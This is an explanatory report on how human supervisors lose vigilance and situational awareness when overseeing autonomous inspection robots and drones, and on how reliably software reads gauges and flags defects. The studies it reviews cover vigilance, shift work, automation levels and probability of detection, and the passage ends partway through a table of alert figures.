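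The experiment cannot establish MIT News's claim that people performed better with a little distraction, because everyone had the same distractions available and chose how much to use them. The runner-up may simply have been good at keeping track of two things. Across all participants, those with more directed attention tended to score higher, although the correlation was modest (0.37) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With one new target an hour, a lucky glance could also have changed someone's rank considerably.

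The runner-up does show that a person can look away often and still supervise well if they keep looking back. He checked his screen about every 86 seconds. At the substation, where the robot reaches a new inspection point every two minutes, a supervisor who did the same would look at least once per point. They would notice a robot that had stopped, because it would still be there at the next glance. They might miss someone walking briefly through the yard, and a glance is too short to judge a thermal image that needs 30 seconds of study.

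The range of scores is more worrying for an operating organisation than the average, because a control room with one supervisor on duty depends on how well that person performs. Some participants did better than people in an earlier, busier ten-minute version of the simulation, but five of the 30 destroyed no hostile targets in four hours.

### Two hours of checking the software's suggestions

Supervisors in the four-hour experiment had few findings from the vehicles to judge. Wohleber and colleagues studied work closer to image checking. Their 131 participants, psychology students with an average age of 20, trained for about an hour. Each then supervised four simulated drones for two hours, with roughly two small tasks a minute.

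The two most important tasks involved pictures from the drones. In the easier one, the participant counted green diamonds among other green shapes. In the harder one, the participant checked whether the software had correctly marked the hostile tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones in their proportions and gun length. Each task came up 60 times, and each time the software recommended an answer that the participant could accept or change. The picture disappeared after 30 seconds for the diamonds and 20 for the tanks.

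The software's recommendations were right 87% of the time for about half the students and only 60% of the time for the rest. Wohleber and colleagues measured the share of recommendations that the students accepted, the share of pictures that they never opened, and their accuracy.

With the unreliable software, accuracy on the tanks held fairly steady for 45 minutes and then fell for an hour. At its lowest, between 90 and 105 minutes, it was about two standard deviations below its starting level, a very large drop. With the reliable software, accuracy dipped by a smaller amount between 60 and 90 minutes. Performance at counting diamonds declined much less in the second hour. After 45 minutes, participants also began to leave more pictures of both kinds unopened.

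Accuracy on the tanks then recovered in the final 15 minutes. The map showed the drones approaching the ends of their routes, so participants could tell they had nearly finished. If mental depletion were the only cause of the decline, accuracy should not have recovered just because the task was almost over. This suggests that motivation was part of the problem.

The pattern fits Warm's account in one respect, because the harder task and the less reliable software produced the larger decline. But the students rated their workload at only about 36 out of 100, and they did not become more distressed, although people usually do in demanding vigilance tests. Their engagement, a measure of energy, interest and concentration, fell sharply. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that even light work slowly drained the students' resources, and that a loss of motivation made this worse.

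The most unexpected result was that the students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as time passed on the tank task. If tired people save effort by trusting the machine, they should have accepted more. At first they agreed with the software more often than its accuracy justified, but by the end they agreed with it too seldom. The decline was steepest with the unreliable software, where participants may have learned how often it was wrong. But it also happened with software that was right 87% of the time, where it probably led to more wrong answers.

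Wohleber and colleagues think that weighing a recommendation may have felt like an extra task, so tired participants dropped it. Late in a shift, an inspection supervisor could likewise ignore the readings the software highlights and judge the pictures unaided. A designer who worries only about supervisors trusting the software too much would not expect them to ignore it.

The timing of these changes is less certain than their direction. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine pictures of each kind, so a few difficult ones could lower the result for the whole period. Students with the reliable software did noticeably worse on the tanks between 15 and 30 minutes, then recovered, which fatigue does not easily explain.

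### When the quieter watch was the worse one

Kelley and colleagues compared a quiet watch with a busy one. Their participants were 22 American soldiers, not specifically drone operators. Each sat in a drone simulator and watched a map, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile symbol appeared. They did this for two hours at four events a minute and for two hours at 19 a minute, with a 15-minute break in between. Half had the quiet watch first.

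On the quiet watch, accuracy was about 92% in the first 15 minutes and 88% in the next 15, then stayed at roughly 80% for the remaining hour and a half. On the busy watch, it averaged about 91% and did not decline significantly.

Warm's account would predict the opposite, because 19 events a minute should use up mental resources faster than four. The result therefore favours underload as the explanation, but only weakly. The full statistical comparison of the two watches found no significant difference, partly because pandemic delays had kept the sample small. The decline on the quiet watch only just reached significance when the researchers analysed it separately. In a second session, the soldiers' accuracy on the busy watch also fell over time.

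The soldiers also had to avoid caffeine for 16 hours beforehand. Few control room workers on night shifts have to do this, and coffee might have slowed the soldiers' decline.

The tank task and the soldiers' results together suggest that supervisors can lose attention both when the work is difficult and when it is boring. An inspection shift could easily include both, with an hour of similar thermal images followed by an hour in which nothing happens. Making the work easier would help with the images but might make it harder to stay attentive during the empty hour.

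### Drone crews on real shifts

Unlike students and volunteers, who can leave after a few hours, military drone crews have to come back the next day. *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) studied 28 people who worked on Predator drone missions over Afghanistan and Iraq from a base in Nevada. The 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and three intelligence staff worked shifts of eight and a half hours.

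Before and after a shift, each person took a ten-minute test, pressing a button whenever a number appeared. Reactions were 10.9% slower on average after the shift, and the slowest tenth of responses took 17.8% longer. Average reaction time increased most on the night shift, which matters for anyone supervising a substation robot that makes its rounds at night.

The pilots also flew a short manoeuvre in a simulator before and after a shift. Their airspeed errors were nearly three times as large after the shift, but their heading errors hardly changed.

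Crews reported moderate or higher boredom, and the more bored members tended to react more slowly. More than half met the questionnaire's criteria for a sleep disorder caused by shift work, compared with 7% of a group who flew aboard radar aircraft.

These professionals became bored and tired despite their training and the lives at stake. But the researchers tested them only before and after the shift, so their slower reactions could have come from quiet watching, being awake for a long time, or the time of day. The test also does not show whether anyone missed something during the mission.

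The squadron then changed its schedule to six days on and three days off, with crews moving to a different shift each month. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 66 pilots and sensor operators in December 2006 and found that fatigue was essentially unchanged (*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, 2008). Nearly half were so sleepy in daily life that their work and safety were likely to suffer. Tvaryanas and colleagues found no better rota through computer modelling and concluded that the squadron had too few people to give anyone enough time to recover. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports, and exhausted crew members may have been more likely to respond.

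*Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications* (1998) reported more encouraging results from an earlier simulation. Four two-person crews each carried out three missions of eight to ten hours. Their performance did not decline over a mission or from one mission day to the next, although there were signs of trouble at night. With only four crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline. Each person also had a crewmate, who may have made the hours less monotonous than they would be for a supervisor alone in a control room.

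Studies of shift work in other jobs mostly find that people perform worse at night. *Summary of the Performance Effects of Sustained Operations* (Gawron, 2015) reviews experiments in process control, where people supervise industrial equipment, as in a plant's control room. Longer shifts made their reaction times on a reasoning test more variable, and night shifts made their reactions slower.

In air traffic control, the beginning of a watch can be risky as well. Thompson and colleagues cite two studies in which controllers became slower to detect conflicts between aircraft, and missed more of them, over two hours. But they also cite a study of operational errors in which mistakes were most frequent in the first 15 minutes after a controller took over a position, and nearly half came within the first 30 minutes. Controllers who frequently change positions spend much of their time in those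 early minutes, which may explain part of this pattern. Still, a supervisor who has just taken over may be alert but know little about what the robot has been doing.

### How researchers measure awareness

Alertness is different from situational awareness, which means knowing what is going on. A fast reaction to a flashing number is evidence only of alertness. Researchers use several methods to assess a supervisor's situational awareness, and each method misses different things.

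In a *freeze probe*, researchers stop a simulation without warning and ask the supervisor about it. The best-known version, Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, tests whether the person perceives what is happening, understands it and can anticipate what will happen next. At a simulated substation, the questions might be where the robot is, why it has slowed down and whether its battery will last the round. Researchers can then compare the answers with what was actually happening in the simulation. But they cannot freeze a real plant, and the method relies on memory, so it can penalise a supervisor who does not remember the battery charge but knows where to look it up. On a quiet watch, the interruption may also make the supervisor more alert, reducing the drowsiness the researchers want to measure.

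A *live probe* is a question the supervisor is asked while the work continues, and researchers record how quickly and correctly the supervisor answers. The four-hour experiment included live probes in a chat window. Participants who spent more time operating the system tended to answer less accurately, so a busy supervisor is not necessarily well informed. A slow answer is hard to interpret, because the supervisor may be unaware of the situation or just occupied with something urgent. Each question also hints at what to look at next.

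People can also rate their own awareness after a task. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, used such a questionnaire with 18 people who watched simulated cars and drones. They cite a direct comparison in which freeze probes measured what people knew, while questionnaire scores were more closely related to their confidence. This is a serious weakness for inspection, because a supervisor who has not noticed a hot joint has no reason to report poor awareness.

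Eye tracking doesn't interrupt supervisors and could in principle run all night. It records where they look, but not why they look there or what they take in. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) presents a tool that records people's gaze as they watch video of two robots, then replays some of the moments when their eyes moved and asks them to explain why they looked where they did. People may forget or invent their reasons. Because the tool starts from shifts of gaze, it is also less suited to explaining why somebody stared at one picture for a minute and missed the fault in it.

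The filming in the four-hour experiment had a similar limitation because it largely missed mind-wandering, one of the main suspected causes of lost awareness. Someone who daydreamed while facing the screen would have counted as attentive, so the figure of 34% for directed attention may be too high.

### How far the results apply to inspection

The studies differ greatly in how long people watched and how often they had something to do.

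| Study | Time on watch | How often something came up |
|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | 2 hours | A double jump every 2.5 minutes on average |
| Cummings and colleagues | 4 hours | A plan to review every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and a new target every hour |
| Wohleber and colleagues | 2 hours | A task about every 30 seconds |
| Kelley and colleagues, quiet watch | 2 hours | An event every 15 seconds |
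| Wang and colleagues | About 10 seconds before each hazard | A hazard in every trial |
| The invented substation | 8 hours | A reading every 2 minutes, and a call for help about once a night |

The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why the length of a session can be misleading. Each participant's session lasted one and a half to two hours but was divided into 18 trials. In each trial, the vehicle travelled for about ten seconds before other vehicles converged on it. The results help to compare displays for spotting a sudden hazard, but they provide very little evidence about how well a supervisor stays aware in the fifth hour of a shift, when they don't know whether anything will happen.

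Even the soldiers' "quiet" watch had eight times as many events as the substation has readings. The four-hour experiment best matches waiting for a robot to call, and Wohleber and colleagues' experiment best matches checking images, although its two picture tasks together produced one image a minute, twice the substation's rate.

Experienced inspection supervisors should recognise faults better than students do, because they know what a healthy transformer looks like. They probably would not stay attentive for longer, given how bored and slow the Predator crews became. Real consequences may raise a person's effort for a while, as the approaching end did for the students, but the crews' experience suggests that the effort does not last a whole shift.

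Because a legged robot can safely stand and wait, inspection is more forgiving of a late reaction than military flying is. For an inspection drone with a low battery, the military results are a closer guide. (How well an inattentive supervisor takes over the controls is a separate problem.)

Thermal images also stay on file, so a supervisor who knows that their attention lapsed at three o'clock can go back at four to the images they missed. In contrast, Mackworth's double jump was over in a second, and the pictures of tanks disappeared after 20 seconds. Stored images do not help if the supervisor looked at one, thought it was normal and moved on, because nothing would prompt a second look.

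Real faults are also far rarer than the events in these experiments. If one reading in 5,000 shows a fault that needs action, a supervisor who checks 240 readings a night would see one about every three weeks. Participants in a two-hour experiment meet dozens of events and know that the researchers put them there, but the supervisor has good reason to expect no faults on any given night.

None of these studies measured supervisors over weeks of routine inspection. Cummings and colleagues ran one four-hour session per person. Thompson and colleagues followed crew members for several days, but based their reaction-time results on a single shift. Tvaryanas and colleagues returned to the same squadron more than a year later, but asked people about their fatigue rather than about what they had missed.

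Those weeks could make a supervisor more or less likely to notice a change. One who has seen the same joint at 45 degrees on 50 nights may notice at once when it reaches 60, even if the software does not highlight it. Another may have concluded from the same 50 nights that the pictures are not worth opening.

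## Does more autonomy make supervisors worse at taking over?

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that supervisors are less aware of the situation, and slower or worse at taking over, after a machine has been doing the work. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which grows with time on watch, it can affect an alert supervisor ten minutes into a shift because the robot made all the recent decisions.

If the substation robot gets stuck in a gap between two cabinets, the supervisor has to back it out by remote control. That takes skill at driving the robot, an understanding of how it behaves in tight spaces, and knowledge of how it got there. More autonomy could weaken all three, but at very different speeds. Driving skill fades over months, while a supervisor can lose track of the robot's last few moves in seconds.

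### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account. It is about the operators of process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks that could not be automated, which usually include the emergencies.

More autonomy may make supervisors worse at taking over because they get less practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, especially the feel for when and how strongly to act, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. Beginners also have to wait and see what each action does, and may not know how to interpret the result. If the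 supervisor tries to reverse the robot out of the gap and it lurches sideways, they may not know whether the cause is a damaged leg or a clumsy command.

Understanding also fades without use, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this knowledge. The same could happen with inspection robots. A supervisor who drove the robot around the substation to record its route may remember where its feet slip, but a successor hired two years later may never have driven it there.

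An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to the controls by an alarm has to act before building that picture.

Monitoring a robot does not substitute for controlling it, because the supervisor receives less feedback. Making operators keep a log is a traditional remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A legged robot with a worn joint might shift its weight to the other legs and keep walking, so the supervisor would see no sign of trouble until it fell.

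Supervisors usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they suddenly face a task harder than ordinary driving, and they are out of practice. Bainbridge notes the irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

In the invented substation, a reliable robot would give its supervisor little practice. A supervisor who works 200 nights a year handles 200 calls if the robot needs help once a night, but only eight if it needs help once in 25 nights. If one in four of those eight calls requires a takeover, the supervisor drives the robot twice a year. Supervising ten such robots would raise that to 20 times a year, but the supervisor would know less about what each robot had been doing.

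Bainbridge based the argument on other people's studies of plant operators, not on a new experiment. Several of its steps are hard to test in a laboratory because an experienced operator's skills don't fade within a single session.

### What happened when the automation failed

Loss of awareness is easier to test. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. Participants had different amounts of control, from making all the decisions themselves to leaving them all to the program. The program then failed, and they had to continue without it.

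People with poorer situational awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and how much control a person had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the change from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a program choose a route may not remember why the alternatives were worse, as they would if they had chosen it themselves. At the substation, the supervisor might know that the robot entered the gap but not that it did so because the wider path was flooded.

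Endsley and David Kaber then varied which parts of a task the computer took over. Their *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on a simulated control task at a range of automation levels, which divided four functions between person and computer: monitoring, generating options, choosing one, and carrying it out.

While the automation worked, people benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen action. When it failed, people who had been kept from carrying out actions recovered less well. Letting the computer choose among the options reduced workload and improved awareness, but improved performance only slightly. The experiment supports the part of Bainbridge's argument about the value of carrying out the task oneself, but contradicts the idea that every step towards autonomy makes a person less aware.

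### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014, the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more of a given function or extended to a later function, for example from analysing information to choosing what to do. They also distinguished routine performance, when the automation worked, from performance after it failed and people had to do the task by hand.

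The experiments had measured very different things, from the time taken to find a fault to the accuracy of a decision. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, once from least to most automation and once from worst to best result. They treated conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when the rankings match exactly, −1 when they are exactly reversed, and 0 when neither pattern prevails.

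| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally went with better routine performance and worse performance after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The result for breakdowns was statistically significant, the result for awareness was barely significant, and the result for workload narrowly missed significance.

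The averages hide large differences between experiments. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found worse performance with more automation, and the other four found little relation or a slightly positive one. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had one of the strongest negative correlations, −0.84. In Endsley and Kaber's, the correlation was almost zero because performance depended on which function the computer had taken over.

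Ranks also discard the size of an effect. An experiment in which people took one second longer to take over could count as much as one in which they took a minute longer. The −0.34 therefore supports predicting that a more autonomous robot will be harder to take over, but an operating organisation cannot use it to estimate how much longer the takeover will take.

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for the point at which the harm appears. They concluded that it is most likely when automation goes from helping people understand a situation to choosing the response for them. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of those six experiments had measured this performance, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had helped to run both, so the conclusion is better treated as a good hypothesis than as a settled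 rule.

If the hypothesis is correct, the substation supervisor is least prepared to take over detours, the part of the job that looks most successful. The robot chooses its own detours, so the supervisor gets no practice in choosing them and may not know why it took one. When a cable connection is hot, the software only highlights the reading, and the supervisor still decides what to do. If the software dispatched technicians by itself, it would be making that decision too, and the supervisor might then struggle to judge a connection when the software broke down.

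The evidence is also limited because students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. Students who learned a task shortly before the experiment have no long-established skill to lose, so their difficulties after a breakdown are more likely to come from lost awareness than from the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. Supervisors in a real control room could lose both awareness and skill.

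### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning, the critics of level models mentioned earlier, doubted that the lumberjack effect would appear among experts doing complex work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they trace their doubts to a series of experiments that began in 1997, most of them in the control room simulator of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

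*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) directly tested the trade-offs that the meta-analysis predicted. They did not appear when expert operators performed realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant rather than one isolated task.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, disagree with the conclusion. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they argue that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limit what anyone can conclude from the experiment. As the title indicates, they accept that the degree of automation (DOA) made no difference in this experiment but deny that it was a fair test of their prediction.

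Part of the dispute is about what counts as a failure. The meta-analysis used experiments in which the automation stopped working and people had to do its job by hand. Real failures are often messier, and Jamieson and Skraaning have since examined several airline accidents to show how complicated they can be. The substation robot might keep walking while its map is off by three metres, so that it photographs the transformer next to each one it is supposed to inspect. Because no function has stopped, the supervisor has to discover the problem before they can consider taking over.

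Expert operators are also hard to recruit, and a small experiment can easily miss a moderate effect. Failing to find a difference is therefore weaker evidence than showing that any difference must be small.

Experts may still be better protected than students, because their years of practice, written procedures and colleagues in the room could each make up for some lost awareness. This would explain why the effect appears in laboratories and not at Halden, but a company with one recently trained supervisor watching a substation alone at night could not count on the same protection.

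Other studies of skilled work also give mixed results. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* describes an experiment on railway signalling in which workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruption. Performance also varied least between people at the highest level of automation. However, the signallers still had working automation during the disruption, whereas the supervisor of a failed robot has to take over without it.

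Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) found in *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking* that automation affected spacecraft docking performance partly by changing operators' workload and awareness. In their statistical model, automation was associated with lower workload and better awareness, and both were associated with better docking. But they also concluded that automation can impair highly experienced operators in several ways. It may interfere with methods that already work for them.

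### How a rover's users misunderstood it

Most of these experiments compared people at a single moment. In *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (2007), Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen instead observed scientists over two years as they remotely directed a rover searching for signs of life in Chile's Atacama Desert. The researchers examined how misunderstandings between the scientists and the rover changed as the rover became more autonomous.

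When the rover had little autonomy, the scientists' main difficulty was that they did not know enough about its surroundings or what had happened in the field. When it had more autonomy, they had trouble understanding why it had made particular decisions.

Both problems could arise at the substation. A supervisor who is driving the robot may not know that a cable drum lies just outside the camera's view. If the robot is directing itself, the supervisor may see that it has skipped six inspection points but not know whether it was saving its battery, avoiding an obstacle or lost. A wider camera angle would solve the first problem but not the second. If the robot was lost, using its own map to drive it back to the skipped points could make matters worse.

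The study's technology is now outdated, and the study was not a controlled experiment. Over two years of fieldwork, the users' experience and way of working can change along with the rover's autonomy. The scientists were also planning the rover's work rather than taking over in an emergency. The study is still useful because it makes "poor awareness" more specific. Autonomy can remove one kind of misunderstanding and introduce another, so an overall awareness score might hardly change even when the supervisor's questions become completely different.

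### Stepping in at the right time and in the right place

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) kept the robot's autonomy constant and compared operators with different levels of expertise. Novices intervened early and did no better than the robot alone. The detailed results separate skill at choosing when to intervene from skill at choosing where to send the robot.

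Everyone watched the same recorded runs, so the researchers could compare when each person intervened with a reference point ten seconds after the robot got stuck at a planned failure. Participants intervened by setting a single waypoint, which ended the run. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

Most participants, whatever their experience, put the waypoint close to the robot, but they set it at different angles. Experienced participants turned the robot away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often chose an angle that led to a slow recovery or an unnecessary detour, and in one tunnel they sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. Some novices' interventions left the robot covering less ground than it would have unaided. The supervisor of the robot between the cabinets could make a similar mistake by responding promptly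 but turning it further into the gap.

Confidence was a poor guide to ability. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates only 4.2. Intermediates may have known enough to recognise what could go wrong. An operating organisation that let supervisors judge their own readiness to take over might therefore approve the wrong ones.

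The differences between groups are less certain than reported, because the experienced group was very small and the analysis treated the 108 runs as separate observations, although each person contributed four. The tunnel also affected timing much more than expertise did. Each person could intervene only once per run, so nobody had to recover from their own bad intervention, which is a large part of a real takeover.

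The experienced participants had used the simulator for one to five years, some of them daily. A supervisor who drives a reliable robot twice a year would need a very long time to get as much practice. Autonomy could therefore prevent people from becoming experts at all, which is a different problem from experts losing their skill.

### More to grasp in the air

The type of robot affects how much a supervisor has to understand before taking over. Wang and colleagues compared people monitoring a simulated car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles closed in at once, from any of eight ground-level positions around the car or 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants then reported how many had approached, from where and in what order.

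With video screens alone, the average awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. The average workload score rose from 4.7 to 5.4.

Much of the apparent large drop in awareness comes from how the questionnaire is scored. It adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of how demanding the situation was. Higher demand lowered the drone's score by about 5.6 points and poorer understanding lowered it by 2.1, while greater attention raised it by 2.4. The drone scene was designed to be harder, with more positions and an extra dimension, so the higher demand ratings were expected. The fall in understanding is more direct evidence of lost awareness, and it was fairly small.

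Wang and colleagues did not vary the level of autonomy, and their participants never took control of a vehicle and had unlimited time to answer. The experiment is therefore evidence about how a takeover begins. A drone's supervisor probably has more to work out before touching the controls than a ground robot's supervisor does, and outside the laboratory tends to have less time to do it.

### Robots that can wait and robots that cannot

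Bainbridge's advice on emergencies depends on how long a process can be left alone. If shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If the process can run for several minutes while someone works out what is happening, a person can shut it down. An aircraft in flight is harder to deal with because a person or a machine has to stabilise it.

Most ground inspection robots are at the easy end of this range. When the substation robot stops between the cabinets, the supervisor can replay its last minute of video, look around with its camera and telephone a colleague. This delays the round but restores much of the awareness the supervisor lost while the robot was walking by itself. The delay Endsley and Kiris measured after a failure would hardly matter here.

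However, waiting does not restore driving skill. A supervisor who last drove the robot five months ago will be just as clumsy after ten minutes of study and could still break one of its legs. If the robot is safe where it is and blocks nobody, it may be better to leave it for a technician in the morning.

Supervisors can also get used to having time to respond. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on people and automation. It reports, among other findings, that people may take longer to resume control when they feel no time pressure, and respond more slowly when they are doing several tasks. A slow response is mostly harmless with a legged robot in a fenced yard, but it could be dangerous if the same person also supervises drones and carries the habit over to them.

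Stopping is not safe, for example, for a drone in rising wind, because hovering uses up the battery. The autopilot hides the problem by tilting the drone further into the wind to hold its position, so the picture may stay steady until almost no power is left in reserve. Suppose the drone can fly at 15 metres a second through the air and has to return 600 metres against the wind. If the wind blows at 10 metres a second, the flight takes two minutes. At 13, it takes five, and at 15 the drone cannot get back at all. A supervisor who spends three minutes understanding the situation may take over a drone that no pilot could bring back.

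If the thrusters of a tethered underwater vehicle stop in a current of half a metre a second, the vehicle can drift 15 metres in half a minute, perhaps into the structure it was inspecting. The tether limits how far it can go but can also snag. If the vehicle has steered itself around three legs of a platform, the supervisor has to bring it back around them in reverse order to avoid wrapping the tether. A supervisor who has been watching passively may not remember the route. A display of the tether's path would help, provided that it still worked after the failure.

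Some ground robots also cannot safely stop and wait. One that stops in a strongly radioactive area keeps absorbing radiation that can destroy its electronics, and one that stops on an escape route may endanger people during a fire. The type of robot is therefore only a rough guide to how long it can wait, since a legged robot that could stay in one corridor all night might have to leave another within a minute.

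For failures that leave a little time, Bainbridge suggested that people could "buy time" with responses practised until they are automatic. A drone pilot might learn to move away from the structure before diagnosing the fault. For failures that take only seconds, the machine needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the process. The equivalent for an inspection drone that cannot land itself safely in strong wind is to keep it on the ground on windy days.

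## Who checks what the robot reports?

A robot can complete its route without a human taking over and still miss a defect, so someone has to check the data as well as the robot. That person checks that the robot covered every inspection point, that the images and readings are usable, that the alerts are real, and that no defect failed to trigger an alert. The supervisor may do this during the mission or the next morning, or the operating organisation may assign it to a separate reviewer.

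### Did the robot photograph the right thing?

A tick beside an inspection point may mean only that the robot stopped there and took a picture. A parked van may have blocked the view, or an error in the map may have pointed the camera at the neighbouring transformer. The reviewer can catch both by comparing the picture with one from an earlier round.

The list of points can also have gaps. *Autonomous 3D Visual-Thermal Inspection for Utility-Scale Solar Farms* (2026) notes that drones survey large solar fields efficiently, but many of the connectors, cables and fasteners that fail are underneath the panels, where an overhead camera can hardly see them. A drone could therefore photograph every panel and still miss a connector that is about to burn out. At the substation, "60 out of 60" doesn't mean much until somebody who knows the equipment has confirmed that the 60 points cover the faults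 that matter.

Thermal images need particular care because viewpoint, obstructions and reflections can distort them. Bare, shiny metal gives off little heat radiation and reflects its surroundings, so a hot joint may look cool, and a cool one may look warm because it reflects something warm nearby. A second image from another angle is a simple way to check for reflections, which usually move when the camera does.

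Software can do some of this checking while the robot is still at the inspection point. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a detector that ran on a Spot robot as it inspected gauges. It checks for known failures, such as systematic misreadings, and for images unlike those in its training data. Recognizing a known failure can help the supervisor choose a remedy, though an unfamiliar image shows only that something is odd. The robot can take another picture immediately in both cases. If a reviewer finds the problem the next morning, they can send the robot back, but the load on the transformer may have changed by then.

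### Can software read a gauge?

Published results range from very good to very poor. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reported in April that Google DeepMind's model for robots read 93% of instruments correctly in the company's own test, up from 23% for its predecessor. The new model zooms in on the gauge, marks points on it and runs code to calculate the reading from the proportions. Without these steps it scored 86%, making twice as many errors. At 93%, about 17 of the substation's 240 nightly readings would be wrong if they all came from gauges.

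University researchers found much lower scores in September. In *InSituMeasure*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 24 vision-language models (AI models that work with pictures and text) on 2,922 tasks from real industrial monitoring. The instruments included several common at substations, such as oil-temperature gauges and pressure dials for the insulating gas SF6. The best model gave the right value and unit 25.7% of the time.

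The two results are compatible because they came from different models and different pictures. Shen and colleagues tested general-purpose models on pictures that include haze, stains, reflections and awkward angles. Their result is the better guide to what happens if an operating organisation connects an ordinary chatbot model to its robot's camera. Google's result shows what a model developed for the job can do, but a buyer would still have to repeat the test on its own gauges.

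Some of the errors are within the buyer's control, because whoever records the robot's route can choose stopping points that give the camera a better view. Shen and colleagues traced 20.7% of the wrong values to the camera's viewpoint, 18.3% to partial obstruction and 37.1% to a mixture of causes.

Confident errors are harder to deal with. When asked to read oil-level gauges, many models answered with stray letters or words from the picture, such as "STOP". Any reviewer would notice that, but a plausible wrong number is easy to miss. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) is an older test in which the best model read 30.2% of real instruments correctly. One model answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock pictures, apparently because it had learned to expect that time. A gauge-reading model with a similar bias would report the usual pressure even when the pressure had dropped.

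Moving needles are also hard for models to read. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) filmed three types of gauge in steady light as a machine moved the indicators smoothly, then showed the 54 videos to four models from OpenAI and Google. To pass, a model had to keep its average error within 5% of the gauge's range and follow the true values closely. Only GPT-5.4 passed, and only on one type of gauge. The other models often repeated a value while the needle moved, or jumped between values in steps. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models look at a few separate snapshots instead of following the motion. Newer models may do better, and most robots photograph gauges instead of filming them. But a trembling needle can itself be a symptom, and a single reading doesn't record the trembling.

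### How often does an inspection find the defect?

*Probability of detection* is the chance that an inspection finds a defect of a given kind and size under given conditions. Engineers usually plot it as a curve against defect size, because large cracks are easier to find than small ones. A single figure such as 95% is an average over the defects in a particular test, so it will be too high for a site whose defects are fainter.

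Measuring the share of defects a robot finds requires knowing which defects were there. *Method of UAV Inspection of Photovoltaic Modules Using Thermal and RGB* (2025) compared a drone survey of solar panels at two sites with an inspection by technicians carrying thermal cameras. The automated system found 96% of the defects and occasionally missed very subtle ones. This figure does not account for defects that both the drone and the technicians missed.

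Planting the defects avoids that problem. Tunukovic et al. (2025), in *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, combined several AI models to analyse a robotic arm's ultrasonic scans of carbon-fibre aircraft material. The models identified 36 manufactured defects. The analysis took about a minute and a half for one sample and under a minute for the other, while people need hours to analyse larger parts.

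EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, has used the same approach for substations. It invited four suppliers to test their robots for a week at its site in Lenox, with staged defects, obstacles and night runs. EPRI has also shown that robots can collect substation data around the clock, but its *Substation Robot Analytics* still lists as a research question what data utilities can collect "confidently".

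A convincing test needs many staged defects. Software that finds only three quarters of defects will still find ten out of ten about 6% of the time. To be 95% sure that the true detection rate is at least 95%, a tester would need to stage 59 defects and have the software find them all, because software with a 95% detection rate would do that just under 5% of the time. Even then, the result would apply only to defects like the ones staged.

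### Thirty nights of alerts

Over 30 nights, the robot at the invented substation takes 7,200 readings. Suppose 0.5% of them show a real fault, and the software detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the sound readings.

| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
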